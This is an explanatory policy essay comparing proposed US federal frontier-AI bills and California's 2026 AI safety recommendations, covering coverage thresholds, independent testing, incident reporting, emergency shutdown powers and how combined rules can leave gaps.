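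Another LessWrong post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, explains that the June draft covered only developers that exceeded its compute threshold and had at least $50 million in revenue the previous year. Those with at least $500 million in revenue also had to publish safety frameworks and undergo an audit twice a year. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore train a frontier model without being subject to the draft's requirements.

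The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan proposed on 23 July, closes that loophole by dividing developers into three tiers. The lowest tier depends on compute alone, so any developer that crosses the threshold has to publish information and report incidents from that day. The two higher tiers also depend on the developer's size, measured by revenue or by spending on AI development. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the spending test is designed to count the money however a company's accounts classify it. The thresholds for the top tier are $5 billion and $10 billion, which would cover about five companies. Each would have to retain a licensed outside verifier for continuous assessment.

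The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license the verifiers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. However, better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

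Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline of a different bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement refers to "frontier models" and "frontier labs" but gives no threshold for either, and the sponsors are still working on the bill's text.

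The bills differ most on what states may do. The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stricter rules. Uniform rules would save companies from reporting the same incident under several laws, but if the federal threshold missed a dangerous model, there might no longer be a state law that covered it. If state and federal rules were both in force, each could make up for the other's mistakes, as the two limits did in the fishing example, but companies would have to pay to comply with both.

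Neither bill is law. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If the bill lapses, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### California's recommendations

California may act sooner. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, including its kill switch (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November.

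Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as AI designing its own replacement with no human involved.

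That description would make a poor legal definition. A company could leave nearly all the work to AI, have one employee approve each new design, and argue that a human had taken part. A cap would work better if it limited how much of the research AI does, or how much compute the company gives the AI. The proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act takes the second approach.

It is also unclear whom the standards would cover. The Governor's announcement refers to "all AI developers", which taken literally would include the start-ups that the legislature exempted in 2025. Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. A duty to report accidents might reasonably apply to all developers, but independent testing at every stage would be far too expensive for most small companies.

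The recommendations need legislation to take full effect. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to move quickly on it, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

| Part | Proposed in | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | FRONTIER Act | No input directly, but uses an input to decide who is covered |
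| Revenue and spending thresholds | FRONTIER Act | Nothing directly, but they decide which duties apply |
| Safety standards or frameworks | All three | Activities, such as how a company trains and secures a model |
| Independent testing or checks | All three | Capabilities, if a test result can trigger a duty or a ban |
| Incident reports | All three | Nothing directly |
| Emergency shutdown | California, SAFE AI Act | Uses, possibly including use inside the company |
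| Cap on self-improving AI | California | An activity, or an input if the cap counts compute |

Most of these parts give officials more information about AI development without restricting it. Independent testing becomes a capability limit only when a law specifies which results would prevent a release or require stronger safeguards. The cap on self-improving AI is the only part that could routinely slow development, and so far California has proposed only the power to set one.

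### More rules, more gaps

Every added rule needs staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, about two for each of the eighteen or so models that CSIS counted above 10^25 FLOP. If the EU keeps its threshold and the median forecast of 165 models by the end of 2028 is right, the same team would have more than four models per person. A better filter could reduce this workload, but someone would have to maintain it as well as run the tests.

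A model can also change between tests. A developer might pass every test in January and then improve the model a little each month. No single update would justify another full round of testing, but by June the model might be able to do something that the evaluators had ruled out. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to define which changes are substantial. A sensible definition would add up all the changes since the last test, so that a company couldn't avoid a new test by making many small updates.

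A combined rule can also miss every case that either of its measures misses. California imposes its heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a company avoids them by staying below either. If exceeding one threshold were enough, a dangerous model would escape only if both measures missed it, but the law would also cover more harmless companies. Lawmakers will prefer to require both if they worry more about burdening start-ups than about missing a dangerous model.

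One part of a combined rule can make another less effective. New England once set a minimum size for yellowtail flounder to protect young fish. Crews threw back nearly 46.5 million undersized flounder between 1987 and 1992, almost 60% of the catch, and many discarded fish die. Similarly, an AI law that imposes expensive duties after a bad test result gives companies a reason to test less thoroughly, which makes the tests less informative.

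Independent evaluators reduce that problem, but they still depend on companies to report what happens between tests. Iceland faced a similar problem with crews throwing fish away. It introduced high fines for discarding, but also let crews land a fixed percentage of bycatch without counting it against their quotas. Discarding fell, and scientists could estimate fishing mortality more accurately. An AI law could likewise punish a company severely for hiding a dangerous result and much less for reporting one promptly, as long as the company still had to fix the problem.
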